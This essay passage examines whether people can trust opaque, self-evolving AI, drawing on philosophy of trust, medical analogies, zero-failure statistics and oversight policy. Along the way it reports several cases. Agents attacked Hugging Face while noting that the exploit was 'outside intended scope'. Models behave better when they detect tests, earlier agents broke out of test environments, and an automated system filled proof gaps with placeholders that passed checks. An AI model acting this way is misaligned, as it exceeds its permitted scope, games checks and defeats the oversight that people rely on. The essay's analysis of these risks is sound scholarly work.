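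Talking to a model may be useful even when the model might be deceptive. Researchers could alter part of the network while the model is talking and ask it to explain what changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. Because the researchers would know what they had altered, they could check the model's account against it. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes it had not chosen. This is still only a proposal, and Lindsey's experiments suggest that even an honest model would often fail to notice the change.

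Having the model teach people is more promising when the aim is to learn about the world from it. A chess player can test an idea from AlphaZero in a game without having to trust AlphaZero's explanation of it, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line.

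## What follows for trust

According to premise 7, people should not trust a system they can neither comprehend nor audit. Not trusting a system can mean having no good reason to depend on it, or believing that it will do harm. Ignorance supports only the first. For example, if you know nothing about a stranger, you have no good reason to lend him money, but you also shouldn't call the police on him.

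### Reliance, trust and warrant

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from *reliance*. A person who relies on a stool may be hurt and annoyed if it breaks, but they won't feel betrayed, because the stool had no intentions towards them. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) use the word "trust" for AI because people treat AI models as if they had intentions, although the researchers think the models have none.

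That last assumption looks less safe now. Axios quotes the written reasoning of one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded that they should continue. Whether or not this counts as an intention in the human sense, the agent was able to stay within its task and did not, so a person dealing with such a system needs to know what it will do as well as what it can do.

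Jacovi and colleagues argue that people always trust a model with something in particular, which the paper calls a *contract*. A person trusts a model with a contract if they believe it can keep to the contract and they accept the risk that it won't. Someone might trust a model to translate a letter but not to manage a bank account. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusted his word processor with simple documents, expected it to crash on long ones, and became wary of many of its functions after every upgrade. A self-evolving system would keep changing, so its users would have reason to be wary most of the time.

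Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to test this is to change how good the system is and see whether people's trust changes too. Suppose a loan officer follows a model's credit scores in 90 per cent of cases, and the bank quietly swaps in a model that makes twice as many mistakes. If the officer still follows 90 per cent of the scores months later, the trust probably came from something else, such as a polished interface, and so was unwarranted even when the original, excellent model was in use.

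Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from seeing how the system reasons and approving of it, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the system's behaviour, as a patient might trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses.

Only intrinsic trust requires comprehension, and comprehension alone isn't enough for it. A person can follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing a disease without knowing whether it is a good one. Similarly, even if researchers fully explained a system with alien priorities, people might not be able to tell whether its reasoning was sound. Premise 7 therefore depends on whether extrinsic trust also fails.

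### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

Scientists already depend on computations that no person could check step by step. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this practice for computer simulations. It starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. One good cup from a bad machine is luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works to expect that.

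Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman did, because they think scientists should be able to give reasons for considering a simulation reliable. They list four sources of such reasons: checks of the program against its equations and of its results against the world, comparisons between different models, the history of the techniques, and expert judgement.

Their example of comparing models is a pair of influenza simulations. One represented individual Italians and their contacts. The other divided the population into map cells linked by travel and assumed that people within each group mixed evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although in the simpler one it infected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population. The agreement gave scientists a reason to believe the timing, and they could explain the difference in infections by the simpler model's assumption of even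 mixing.

Some of these sources are less useful than others for a self-evolving AI. People can still compare its answers with the facts, but they can't check whether a language model implements the right equations, because nobody has written equations for good advice. Two language models may agree because they learned the same mistake from the same internet text, or from each other. The history of a technique is less useful when the technique keeps changing. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement a weak source on its own.

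They also concede that the methods used to show a simulation is reliable must themselves be reliable, and they can't say where this chain ends. For a simulation, it usually leads back to mathematics and measurement. If an AI system tests its own successor, part of the chain leads back to that same system. Some AI models also detect tests and behave better during them, whereas a simulation of influenza behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

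### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know why lithium stabilises people's moods. The philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to argue that careful testing matters more than explanation when causes are poorly understood. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend towards one, and identified London as the leading opponent of requiring explainability.

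Medical explanations have often been wrong. For a long time surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because theory suggested that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A patient who had asked why she needed the operation would have received a convincing but false explanation. Explanations of AI can mislead too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that practitioners seem less able to catch a model's major errors when the model emphasises explanations.

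Critics reply that drug trials carry over to new settings better than tests of AI do. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but couldn't grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They answer that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, just as with the participants in a drug trial, and that an explainable model can also fail in a new setting. This seems right for eye scans, but it is much harder to tell whether a new request resembles the trillions of words used to train a language model.

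A study of pneumonia suggests that testing a model's accuracy isn't always enough to justify trusting it. A neural network was better than the alternatives at predicting which patients would die, but it rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than others. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. The hospital would arguably have been at fault for using the scores to answer the wrong question, but someone would still have had to notice the mistake, and the network's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed it.

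The comparison with lithium fits a self-evolving system worst. Pharmacies dispense the same substance that was tested in trials, whereas a self-evolving system changes itself after approval. Doctors also decide who should take lithium, while an autonomous system makes such decisions itself. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against *autonomous* black boxes compelling, but not the case against opaque tools whose advice a doctor can reject.

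### The comparison with people

Parents trust a babysitter without knowing how the babysitter's brain works. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that even intensive-care doctors decide whom to admit partly by intuition, and reports the complaint that people hold AI to a double standard. The complaint has some force, but trust between people has supports that may be missing with AI.

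People can trust each other partly because they share the same biology. Parents who have just met a babysitter already know that she gets tired, feels pain and would almost certainly be horrified if she hurt a child. For an AI, a character learned from human writing may be a partial substitute, though a less dependable one if the system learns mostly from its own trials.

Long acquaintance also helps build trust, and testers can get to know a model faster than they could a colleague. They can put identical copies of it into the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time, which no employer could do with a job applicant. But what they learn may hold only until the next version.

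People's power is usually limited too. When a thousand clinics each employ a doctor who tends to overlook a different rare disease, a patient can get a second opinion at another clinic, but that doesn't help if all the clinics use the same model and overlook the same disease. People also demand more safeguards as power grows, which is why many banks require two signatures on a large payment. METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, and that reason will weaken as the models improve.

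The threat of punishment is another basis for trust. A doctor who lies to patients can lose a licence, an income and friends, but a court can't do much to a model. It can punish the developer, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in a developer as ordinary trust between people. That trust covers what the developer knows about the model and can control, which may not be much if the system is opaque. The threat of retraining might deter a system that cares about its own future, but it would also give that system a reason to hide what it had done.

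This means people have to rely more on an AI's record than they would on a person's, though it doesn't show that the AI will behave badly.

### What 10,000 clean trials show

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses. If the uses are independent, it has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* of them without a failure. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, looks for the largest *p* at which a clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

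(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, it could still fail about 300 times a day at that rate.

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per day at a million uses |
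|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a system that would fail 100 times a day at this scale has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 10,000 trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the same rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed any of their patients. It takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

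The trials have to be independent. If a developer's 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 situations, and the wording makes no difference to the result, the developer has only 100 trials and the first row of the table applies. Earlier knowledge also matters, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A surgeon who makes a small change to a safe operation has good reason to expect few problems. Someone testing a new AI agent knows that earlier agents have broken out of their test environments, so a clean record should reassure them less.

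The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. It doesn't cover tasks that users invent later, or a system that behaves differently when it detects a test, and more trials of the same kind won't extend the bound to either case.

Strictly speaking, *n* goes back to zero each time a system changes itself. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests a day and the system updates itself every 30 days. No version gets past 300,000 trials, so the developer can never do better than the third row, however many years the system runs. The old trials still count if the update didn't affect the relevant behaviour, but to know that, someone would need to understand at least part of the mechanism. Comprehension is therefore useful even for extrinsic trust, which had seemed not to need it.

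Another option is to count the updates as trials. After 12 monthly updates without a serious problem, the equation gives an upper bound of 22 per cent on the chance that the next update will cause one. Even this bound assumes that the next update will be much like the earlier ones, and a self-improving system may make larger changes as it becomes more capable.

### What to do with a system nobody understands

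Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody should build an AI more capable than people with anything like today's methods. They expect it to have alien aims, and they argue that if it escaped control, people would not get a second try. A clean record from weaker systems wouldn't reassure them, because those systems could not have defeated humanity even if they had tried. The calculation above supports them here, since running more trials doesn't help with a situation that none of the trials included. Their claim about alien aims is weaker, because the evidence for it is mixed. A ban would also have to hold everywhere, and people would lose whatever good such systems might do.

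Pachocki wants to slow scaling rather than stop it, until developers share binding standards, which he calls *safety bars*. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He would base these standards on commitments that companies have already made separately.

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he sees a narrow window in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Later, people may need AI to stop rogue agents as they act, or to protect against engineered pathogens. If a hospital refuses to let an AI it doesn't understand search its network for weaknesses, an attacker with a similar AI may find them first. Withholding trust can therefore be dangerous too,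 though Pachocki says this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

The defence argument is stronger for tasks where people can check the AI's work. When an AI reports a security flaw, engineers can test whether the flaw exists, so they hardly need to trust the AI. They would need to trust it far more if it controlled a power station's defences in real time. Pachocki specifies that the defenders must be aligned, but the dispute is about whether anyone can tell that they are.

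Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Must Not Be Frightened by Silicon Valley's Talk of Braking AI", 2026) finds it contradictory for Pachocki to argue both that his company must stay ahead and that everyone should slow down, and it expects only the first to happen. It also objects to his plan to solve the problem of not understanding AI with an automated researcher that nobody understands. It argues that countries that are behind would never catch up if they slowed down, and that international standards would write the leaders' advantage into law.

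The objection about fairness is serious, and anyone proposing a shared safety bar would have to answer it. The charge of contradiction is weaker, because a company can use its existing models for defence while it delays training the next one. Huxiu also argues that a system can be controllable even if nobody can explain it, since people control the data, the training objective, the optimiser and the off switch. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that an opaque system will lead to disaster, but OpenAI controlled all of these when its models broke into Hugging Face.

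Others would use opaque systems now, within limits that match the evidence. London wants regulators to restrict medical AI to specific tasks on which its accuracy has been tested. He worries about the patients who lose out when doctors reject a better tool. If an opaque test finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 90, choosing the readable test for 10,000 people with cancer means missing 500 more cases. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Blackman and Veerapen cite on the other side of the debate, denies that readable models have to be less accurate, and where they aren't, they are the obvious choice.

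Limiting what an agent can do can also let the same evidence justify more trust. An agent that has passed 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail 300 times a day if it is used a million times a day. Those failures could cost up to £15,000 a day if the agent can spend at most £50 each time, but up to £15 million if it can spend £50,000. Setting such limits is probably the most sensible policy for most of today's systems, provided that the agent can't raise its own limit and that somebody would notice if it did.

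People can trust a result even more when they can check it without relying on the system that produced it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians published a verification the same day, without needing to know how the model had found the argument. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, proposes extending this approach by requiring AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a computer can check.

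Park acknowledges that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question. When one team had an automated system translate the Erdős result into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Someone who knows the mathematics still has to read what the computer has checked. Many decisions, such as whether a bank should lend to a struggling company, also have no result to check until it is too late.

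### When institutions lose the ability to ask

Limits and independent checks depend on people who know enough to set them, and several writers in 2026 feared that the use of AI would leave fewer such people. Park worries about a model that is right often enough to become indispensable to an army or a bank, even though nobody there can say what evidence it left out or whether it answered the question they asked. He calls this "indispensability without intelligibility". As staff hand over more of the work, the institution has less reason to train anyone who could challenge the model.

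Park's evidence is that American universities are training fewer mathematicians. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and Harvard cut its intake by more than half. He attributes these cuts mostly to the turmoil in federal funding, and he is arguing for more money for mathematics. The figures show that expertise is shrinking while the need for it grows, but they don't show that dependence on AI is the cause.

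Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a more direct mechanism, in which supervising AI weakens the skills that supervision needs. A person who approves an agent's actions all day does less of the underlying work, so their judgement gets worse. They also get tired and begin to approve things they have barely read. If the developer treats those approvals as signs of success and trains on them, the next version may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

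Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives them results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise a long series of actions as it goes. They cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Much of their other evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from early studies, so nobody yet knows how large the effect will be after years of working with agents.

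Even investigators have begun to depend on AI. According to Axios, the Hugging Face incident left so much evidence that outside investigators had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that supervisors write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest that employers plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether anyone notices. For example, a bank might slip ten false transactions a month into the ones its staff review. If the staff caught nine in January and only four in June, the bank would know that their approval had become a much weaker safeguard, even if the agent had made no mistakes.
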